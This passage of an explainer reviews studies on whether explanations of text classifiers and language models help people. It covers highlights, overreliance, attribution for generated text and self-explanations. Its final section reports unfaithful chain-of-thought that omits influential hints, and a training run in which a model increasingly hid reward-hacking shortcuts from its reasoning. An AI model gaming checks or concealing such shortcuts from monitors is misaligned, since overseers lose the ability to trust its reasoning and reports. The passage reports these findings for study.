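| Steps of an edit that changes the label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No explanation clearly helped with film reviews, not even the one based on edits, which is the closest to a counterfactual explanation. But the margins of error are too wide to rule out a useful gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes improved people's predictions of the effect of edits by 9.5 points. This was one of two statistically significant results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

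The students also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them with edited inputs. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but didn't clearly improve predictions on either kind of data.

Participants in that study found it hard to remember during the test what they had learned from the explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore alternated training and testing, with one test after every two training examples. They also let people edit each text and see how the output changed. Their classifiers separated real hotel reviews from fake ones, which people can do with only about 60% accuracy. One classifier added up a weight for each word, the other was based on BERT, and both were right nearly 90% of the time. Participants saw highlights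 only during training.

Even with these changes, no explanation clearly helped people guess the output. For the simpler classifier, participants who had seen the word weights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. Guessing is demanding because it requires people to weigh all the words against each other. Arora and colleagues also set an easier task, in which participants had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the review without changing what it said about the stay.

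Participants who could see the weights while editing changed the simpler classifier's label for 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% for those without weights. Their advantage shrank once the highlights were removed. Their edits then lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others, and the two groups changed about the same share of labels (16.0% and 15.0%).

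For the BERT classifier, a general list of influential words gave people an advantage in the tests, but highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients did not. The researchers made the list by training a simple classifier to imitate BERT and taking the words with the largest weights. The list's advantage makes sense, because highlights explain only one review at a time. A commenter who wants to phrase future posts acceptably might also learn more from such a list than from a series of highlighted posts.

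People need to be able to predict the decisions of software that detects AI-written text, because an accusation may depend on them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a test with 36 participants who had a background in computer science, most of whom had never used explanation methods. SHAP helped them most in predicting the detectors' decisions. They rated LIME the most useful, but their predictions were worst when they used it.

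Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may predict a classifier's output from the text alone, without using the explanation. Its success then doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Explanations are meant to reduce it by showing people when the model is wrong. Many studies found that people made better decisions with explanations, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anyone who agreed with it more often would have improved.

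*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants benefited from working with the AI, but adding explanations didn't increase the benefit. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

Counting how often people agree with wrong outputs can exaggerate overreliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake anyway. It is better to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, with 274 people who identified birds in photographs. When participants started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, those who saw no explanation kept their answer 88.8% of the time on average. The figure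 was 83.7% for people who saw the important parts of the image highlighted, 79.3% for people who saw similar photographs, and 72.7% for people who saw both.

The similar photographs seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them followed its bad advice more often. Final accuracy was between 63% and 67% in every group, and was slightly higher without explanations. This result comes from photographs rather than text, but it shows that understanding a model better doesn't always lead to better decisions.

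Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested a more realistic text task. People with a background in law or administration had seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality agreement. They could use a fine-tuned language model's output and stated confidence. The researchers compared participants with the model using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of cases found with the share of answers that are correct.

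| What participants had besides the model's output and confidence | F1 points below the model alone | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| A job role and a "don't know" option | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same, with feedback after each answer | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
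| The same, with feedback and influential training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

In every condition, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 points below the model alone. Feedback made the largest difference, and adding highlights to feedback raised scores by only about one point. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlights were less likely to be right. However, the model was wrong on only about a ninth of the dataset's test examples, so this result comes from few cases.

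Some of the model's apparent errors were due to incorrect labels. In a follow-up using examples that the model had supposedly got wrong, one of the researchers rechecked 29 labels and decided that 11 were incorrect. With the corrected labels, the participants' F1 score on those examples rose from 34.9 to 79.4. The researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning, which favours the participants, but the increase is large enough that people may be better at catching mistakes than the table suggests.

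One alternative is to let the model decide most cases and send people only those it is likely to get wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that if those cases could be picked perfectly, people would need 14 hours for the test set instead of 123, and the combined score would be well above that of their best human-AI team. The best program they tried for picking cases found only 30% of the model's mistakes. Giving such programs the highlights as well made them worse at finding mistakes.

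### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of getting it wrong. If an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a written argument, reading the argument may take as much effort as reading the passage, so people either do the task themselves or just agree with the AI.

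In five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted wrong exits less often.

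In further studies that varied how much effort checking took, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow. A drawn route, for instance, takes less effort to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more money.

The theory explains much of the conflict between experiments, although it also predicted a benefit on medium mazes that didn't appear. But unlike highlighted words, the explanations in these studies could reveal that an answer was wrong. A route through a maze is the argument for the answer, so if it crosses even one wall, the answer is wrong. A highlight on "excellent" shows only that the word affected the output, not that the output is right.

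People can still use highlights to catch an error if they know which words should have mattered. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Selective Explanations*, drawing on a theoretical paper by Chen and colleagues. Most people know that "this" and "to" don't indicate whether a reviewer liked a film, so they can take a highlight on those words as a sign that the model may be wrong. Few people know which words indicate a fake hotel review, so highlights there do little to help them decide whether to trust the output.

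People therefore need some expertise to benefit from highlights, but those who can judge a text quickly don't need an AI in the first place. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues give the example of laptop reviews that average 15 words. In the bird experiment, participants who started out less accurate than the AI improved in every group. Those who started out at least as accurate improved only in the group without explanations, and even there the evidence was weak.

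Highlights are most likely to help with long texts, such as contracts, in which the evidence is hard to find but easy to judge once found. In the follow-up with the model's likely mistakes, participants knew that the AI was probably wrong, yet they more often said the highlights helped them find the relevant passage than prompted them to reason differently. The tags that made Snapchat's moderators faster may have worked similarly.

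Designers can also make people think harder, for example by having them wait before the AI's answer appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Putting scores into sentences

If people misread colours, a program could describe the scores in words instead. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary highlights with two kinds of description in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. The first kind put the highest-scoring words and phrases into fixed templates. GPT-3.5 wrote the second kind after receiving the text with a score after each word. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted a BERT classifier's output from the text and one of these explanations, then rated the explanation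 from 1 to 7.

| | Highlights | Template sentences | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct predictions | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News topics: correct predictions | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News topics: helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News topics: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

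People found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest and most helpful on both tasks, but on news topics they predicted the classifier's output slightly worse with them than with plain highlights. The scores may have contributed little to the better result with GPT-3.5's explanations on film reviews. These explanations often named the predicted label, and although the researchers removed the label and close synonyms, the tone of the remaining words could still reveal it. The study had no group that saw the text without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the three formats helped people predict the classifier's output.

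GPT-3.5 also misreported the scores. In one film review it turned "good premise" into "bad premise". In a news story it listed "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores. It often explained why a word would suit a label, for example by mentioning the emotions people associate with the word. Participants liked these additions, but they came from GPT-3.5's general knowledge, not from the classifier.

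The template sentences can't make such mistakes, because a program copies the words from the scores. For film reviews they were slightly easier to understand than highlights, and for news slightly harder, but people rated them less helpful on both. A site that wants to explain its scores in words would have to choose between sentences people like and sentences it knows match the scores. It could have a newer model write the sentences and use a program to check that every word described as important has a high score, but this check wouldn't catch an invented reason for the score.

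### Fading out words that seem irrelevant

When people explain something, they usually leave out whatever they think the listener doesn't need. Lai and colleagues applied this idea to highlights. They asked people which words matter for judging a film review and trained a small model to predict their answers for other words. The display turned a highlighted word grey if the model predicted that people would find it irrelevant.

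In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with an AI's help, and two of the three groups got highlights based on their own choices. These groups found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they didn't judge the reviews more accurately and found the task more mentally demanding. When choosing words, people who responded to a list of highlighted words approved about 52 on average, while those who had to write down their own came up with only 11, most of them positive.

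The second experiment, with 161 people, used the combined choices of earlier participants, so nobody had to do extra work. When each person got a random set of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary highlights to 81.8% with selective ones, and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. This is one of the clearest benefits in any of these experiments. But accuracy didn't improve with the 20 reviews from the first experiment. Lai and colleagues blame that set of reviews, because participants in the first experiment made most of their mistakes on just two of them. They may be right, but the result needs to be repeated with other texts before a site relies on it.

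The benefit would also be smaller in normal use. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, but it is usually right about 80% of the time. If people behaved the same way at the AI's usual accuracy, they would be right about 86% of the time with ordinary highlights and 90% with selective ones. Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's answer without highlights, so selective highlights may only have undone some of the harm that ordinary ones cause.

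People probably did better because fading out irrelevant words changed what the remaining highlights suggested. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct label rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. The display thus helped people judge the reviews. They also felt that they understood the AI better, even with the set of reviews on which their performance didn't improve.

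That feeling could be misleading, because the method makes a classifier look more sensible than it is. Most people would say that "gay" is irrelevant to whether "I am a gay man" is toxic, so a selective display would fade to grey the one word that reveals the classifier's fault. Only commenters who knew what grey meant would see that the word had still counted.

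## Explaining models that generate text, and models that explain themselves

A text classifier gives one output for each text, so it is clear what an influence score explains. A language model that writes a summary or answers a question produces a long series of outputs. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of the whole response is a product:

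*p*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, … | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Here *x* is the prompt (the text the model starts from), each *y* is a token of the response, and the bar means "given". Once the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for every later step. So each word of a response needs explaining and also helps explain the words after it.

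Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". One explanation for "noir" is the French words before it, because "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely. Another is the English word "black", which supplies the meaning. Integrated Gradients assigns most of the credit to the French words if they can receive scores, and to "black" if only the prompt can.

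### Five choices behind each score

Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states five choices, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- the number to explain, such as the probability of "noir" or the raw score behind that probability
- what stays fixed, meaning the words that remain in the input but never change while the method calculates its scores
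- the output to explain, which could be one token, a phrase or the whole response
- the process that generates the text, which may run from left to right or, as in Steerling-8B, fill in masked tokens in no fixed order
- the parts of the text that can receive a score

Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs, tested the effect of these choices on OLMoE, a small open model, using 120 short questions. When every token could receive a score, the words the model had already written received 29% of the total absolute score, the user's question 25%, and the developer's standing instructions 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, mostly to one that marks the start of the text and carries no content.

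A user who saw highlights based on these scores might conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The 29% measures how much the earlier words of the answer helped to predict the next one, but the user probably wanted to know which words of the question led to the answer. Holding the model's own words fixed and scoring only the prompt comes closer to showing this, and it also changes how the prompt's words rank. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, little more than half of their top five words.

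The exact shares will differ for other models. Nguyen also limited answers to 16 tokens, and in longer answers the model's own words would probably account for a larger share.

Word influence scores also depend on whether they are computed for a token's probability or for the logarithm of that probability. The two always rise and fall together, but the rankings of the prompt's words that they produced had a correlation of only 0.47. At each point on the path that Integrated Gradients follows, the gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. Using the logarithm therefore gives more weight to points where the token is still unlikely, and different words may matter most there.

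Developers also can't always rely on completeness to check such scores. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many "experts" (separate parts of the network), and this choice can change abruptly along the path. Gradients don't capture these jumps. Even with 200 steps, the total of the scores differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed. The ranking was still informative, because for 91% of the tokens tested, removing words in order of their scores had more effect than removing them in random order. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness, so it doesn't strictly apply to these scores, but that isn't a reason to trust them as predictions.

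### Influence that passes through the model's own words

Holding the model's earlier words fixed can hide some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a company's annual report contains the sentence "Sales fell last year", and a model summarises it as "Sales fell, so the firm cut jobs". The report never mentions job cuts, and a developer wants to know whether anything in it led the model to write "cut". The table gives invented probabilities for the original report and for a version with "rose" in place of "fell".

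| | Report with "fell" | Report with "rose" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "fell" after "Sales" in the summary | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "cut" after "Sales fell, so the firm" | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With the start of the summary held fixed, changing the report makes almost no difference to "cut". But if the model wrote a new summary of the altered report, it would almost never begin with "Sales fell", and it would then be unlikely to go on to mention job cuts. The word in the report had a small direct influence on "cut" and a large indirect one, through the words the model had already written.

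Nguyen describes a developer with a similar problem. Most of the score for an invented fact falls on the summary's own words, so the developer wrongly concludes that the source played no part. Nguyen proposes holding those words fixed and scoring only the source. This helps, but in the example above it would still miss most of the influence of "fell". CAGE, a 2025 method that Nguyen mentions, tries to include the influence of earlier generated text on later text.

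Another option is to score the response as a whole. The method that Shilpika and colleagues propose gives each token of the prompt the score

log [ *p*(response | prompt) / *p*(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each token of the response adds a term to the score. In a simplified version that compares "fell" only with "rose", the second word of the summary adds ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38, and "cut" adds ln(0.60/0.55) = 0.09. The total shows that "fell" mattered to the summary, but it doesn't show that the job cuts followed from it. To test that, the developer would have to alter the report and generate new summaries, probably several times, because many systems pick tokens partly at random.

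### Citations and causes

When a chatbot answers from a set of documents, a developer may want scores for whole passages. ContextCite, another method that Nguyen discusses, attributes the full response to the sources in the prompt. Users are more likely to see a citation, a link or footnote that points to a passage. A citation tells them where to look for support. It isn't evidence that the model took its answer from that passage, as these four invented cases illustrate:

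| | Removing the passage changes the answer | Removing the passage changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the answer | The model gives a library's closing time, which appears only in the cited notice | The model says that Canberra is Australia's capital, which it had already learned in training |
| The passage doesn't support the answer | The model reads that sales fell and adds that the firm cut jobs | The model answers from memory and cites an unrelated page |

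A reader who wants to know whether an answer is true mainly needs to check that the passage supports it. They have little reason to care whether the model took the capital of Australia from the passage or learned it in training. The developer who wants to stop the model from inventing job cuts needs to know why it does so, and reading the passage won't reveal that.

To test whether a passage caused the answer, the developer can remove it and see whether the answer changes or becomes less likely. If two passages give the closing time, the developer has to remove both, because either one could be enough to produce the answer. The same applies to a comment with two insults that are each enough to get it flagged.

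Some citations come from a separate program that searches for a matching passage after the model has answered. These citations can support the answer well, but they cannot show where it came from. The model generates other citations as part of its output, and these may or may not reflect how it produced the answer.

### Asking the model for an explanation

The simplest way to explain a model's answer is to ask the model to explain it. This takes one extra request, while LIME or SHAP may need hundreds, and anyone can read the resulting self-explanation. But the model generates the explanation like any other text, one likely token at a time, and a likely explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

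A model can explain an answer that it didn't give. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, took questions that models had got wrong, gave each model the correct answer, and had it write a step-by-step explanation of that answer. On average, these explanations were more useful as examples in later prompts than explanations of the models' original wrong answers. An explanation can therefore be useful without describing how the model reached its answer. The researchers also found that measures of faithfulness for written explanations can disagree substantially, so a developer who selects explanations using one measure may reject some that score well on another.

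Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to name the words that had decided their classification of a review. They masked those words, had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and classified the result. With three words masked in product reviews averaging 11 words, GPT-4o's label changed 93% of the time. In film reviews averaging 213 words, it changed 44% of the time with three words masked and 68% with five. Showing the model a counterfactual first raised the film review figures by at most two percentage points, or two of the hundred reviews tested.

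The experiment didn't include randomly chosen words for comparison. Three new words might reverse the sentiment of an 11-word review wherever the gaps are, so the 93% doesn't show that the model named the right words. The result for long reviews is more informative, since filling a few random gaps would rarely reverse their sentiment.

### Can a model find its own decision boundary?

A self-written counterfactual is easier to test because it is a definite claim about what the model would do. A developer gets the model's answer, asks the model to edit the input so that it would have answered differently, and gives the edited text to the same model in a new conversation. The conversation must be new because the earlier answer and the request for an edit could influence the second answer if they were still in the prompt.

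Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models read short descriptions built from two to four facts and decided whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, fewer than 2,000 in all. The researchers ran every model on every combination, so they knew each model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and those that get the other. This let them find the smallest valid edit, which is almost impossible with ordinary text.

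They measured how far each valid edit overshot:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the smallest valid edit

The distance is the average change across features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. In the income data, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education is the only other feature. Suppose making someone 5 years older would change the answer, but the model makes them 30 years older. The two distances are (5/79)/2 = 0.03 and (30/79)/2 = 0.19, so the excess is 0.16. o3's average excess on this task was also 0.16 when it was free to make any edit.

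| | Any edit that changes the answer | The smallest such edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits on income, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that matched the smallest valid one, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid edits on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, most edits were valid but told the user very little. Asked to change a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, which shows only that very large houses cost more. When the prompt did ask for the smallest edit, the models changed too little. On the income task, nearly two in three of their edits left the answer as it was.

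Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause and found that unstable answers weren't the main problem. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models. When asked to pick the closest of four options, o3 was right in all 1,000 trials, while the models without reasoning training were right in only 58% to 72%.

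A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before giving an edit, and found no explicit attempt to predict its answer. It often described the decision as coming from another model that it had no way to examine. Telling it to predict its own answer to each candidate edit raised the share of valid edits on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

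All seven models are old, and newer ones may do better. But among these seven, neither general ability nor extra reasoning made a clear difference. A company can avoid the worst of the problem by running every edited text in a new conversation and showing only the edits that work. A program could then shrink an excessive edit by undoing parts of it and running the model again each time. The explanation would be based on the model's actual outputs, and the self-explanation would only be a starting point for the search.

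### Why larger models seem to do better

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in September 2026. They tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of self-written edits that changed the model's own answer. It rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. These are the rates for one family of models, Qwen 2.5, with the simplest prompt:

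| Parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| 14 billion | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| 32 billion | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

The average rise of 12 points varies with model size. On film reviews, the rate rises by about 20 points per doubling up to 14 billion parameters and by about 6 after that. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so all their models fall in the range where the rate rises more slowly. It is therefore unsurprising that size did not predict success in their study as it did in the other.

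The tasks also require different knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed with general knowledge of English. Working out how many square feet a house would need for a particular model to value it above $1.5 million requires some knowledge of that model. The simplest prompt in the film review experiment was a request for an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", with no indication that the model was explaining its own decision. A control could test whether one model's edits change another model's answers just as often. If they do, a high flip rate is evidence of skill at the task, not of self-knowledge.

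Most importantly, the flip rate doesn't penalise edits that change more than they need to. An edit that rewrites every critical phrase counts as much as one that changes only the word the answer depended on. By this measure, o3's edits to the house descriptions would get a perfect score. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits and measured how much of the original each one preserved, but they couldn't compare each edit with the smallest one that would have worked. One of their sample edits replaces all three criticisms of a film with praise, though changing one or two might have been enough.

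In the same study, telling a model to name the decisive words first made its edits smaller but less likely to change its answer. It also moved the edits towards words that people had marked as evidence, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

So the two studies are compatible. Larger models are better at writing an edit that reverses their answer, at least on familiar tasks, but that doesn't mean they can identify the smallest edit that would reverse it. An applicant who asks what would have got her letter accepted usually wants to know the smallest change that would have been enough.

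### Training models to explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues point out that the usual training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own answers in other conversations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to add that training. They scored words by replacing them one at a time with "[REDACTED]", and treated the highest-scoring word as the correct explanation. They then trained the model on 50,000 such examples, in one of three formats: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change.

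The experiments used two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On short social media posts, training raised how often the larger model named a word whose removal changed its answer from 14.0% to 25.5%. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%.

These rates look low because many answers don't depend on any single word. On a sample of the training posts, the words found by testing every position changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time, and the smaller model's 34.2%. With two possible labels, that is roughly the best any one-word explanation could do, so the trained models came fairly close to the limit.

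Training on the correct labels for the posts had almost no effect on the larger model's ability to name the right word (14.1%), so the improvement came from practice at explaining rather than from getting better at the task. But the success rate fell after this practice in three of the eighteen combinations of model, task and format. For example, the larger model's edits to sentence pairs changed its answer 24.3% of the time before training and 19.2% afterwards.

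A model trained to name decisive words in posts also got better at blanking out or replacing the right word, which it had never practised. Its word choices improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Models trained in the other two formats didn't improve reliably on new tasks.

This is the best evidence here that models can learn to report something true about their own behaviour, though what they learned is narrow. Doi and colleagues judged the named words by the same kind of removal they had used to choose the training examples, so the models mainly got better at predicting what happens when a word is removed. A one-word explanation also can't describe an interaction between words, such as the one between "not" and "bad" in model A. The training requires access to the model, so a site that rents one from another company usually couldn't do it.

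### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people predict the model's other answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers varied the second question in seven ways, for example by replacing a term with a near synonym, adding a fact or changing "all" to "some".

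The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help users. Their figures support this, but a gain in accuracy this small could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it is worrying because people who feel surer without being more accurate are less likely to check.

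The benefit of the explanation depended on the type of second question. Accuracy rose by six points when that question included an extra fact, and fell by two points for one set of questions written by a language model. On questions that reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss both without the explanation (36%) and with it (40%).

The volunteers' notes help explain the pattern. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that the US school lunch programme gives free or cheap meals to eligible pupils, which helped a volunteer predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One volunteer wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous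 jobs.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains don't show that self-explanations are very useful to people, because the language models were a poor substitute for them. Where a language model and a person had both made a prediction, they agreed only about 60% of the time.

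Half of the comparison used reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before its answer, and half used justifications written afterwards. Reasoning was no better than justifications for the language models acting as judges. The weaker judge's average gains were 30.2 points with reasoning and 31.5 with justifications, and the stronger judge's were 14.9 and 15.6.

### Visible reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. Users may read this reasoning as the explanation of the answer. It is a better candidate than a justification written afterwards, because every token of the reasoning becomes input for the answer and can affect it. But a model can also use information in the prompt without mentioning it in its reasoning.

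Doi and colleagues describe a test of this by Turpin and others (2023), who added hints such as "I think the answer is (A)" to questions. The hints changed models' answers, but the written reasoning often didn't mention them. A user who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument for A and no sign that the hint had influenced the answer. According to Doi and colleagues, later studies suggest that models trained specifically to reason leave out such influences less often, though they still do so.

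A developer can test whether a model's written reasoning steps matter by removing or changing them and letting the model finish its answer. This can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. A large effect also doesn't identify which steps mattered most, as the experiments by Basu and Chakraborty showed.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. A model in training sometimes gets a good score by a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task, and it may mention this in its reasoning. Google accidentally penalised such statements in a small training run that wasn't part of any product. At the start of the run, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end the share was 36.4%, according to figures from the company's safety report quoted in *Vincent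 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google's announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), gives this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The model kept taking shortcuts. Signs of them in its solutions became 26% more frequent, while terms related to them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty, and not just the additional training, likely caused the drop.

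At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is good reason to look more closely at the answer, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Users can't know how a company trained the model, so they can't tell how much that lack means. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do.
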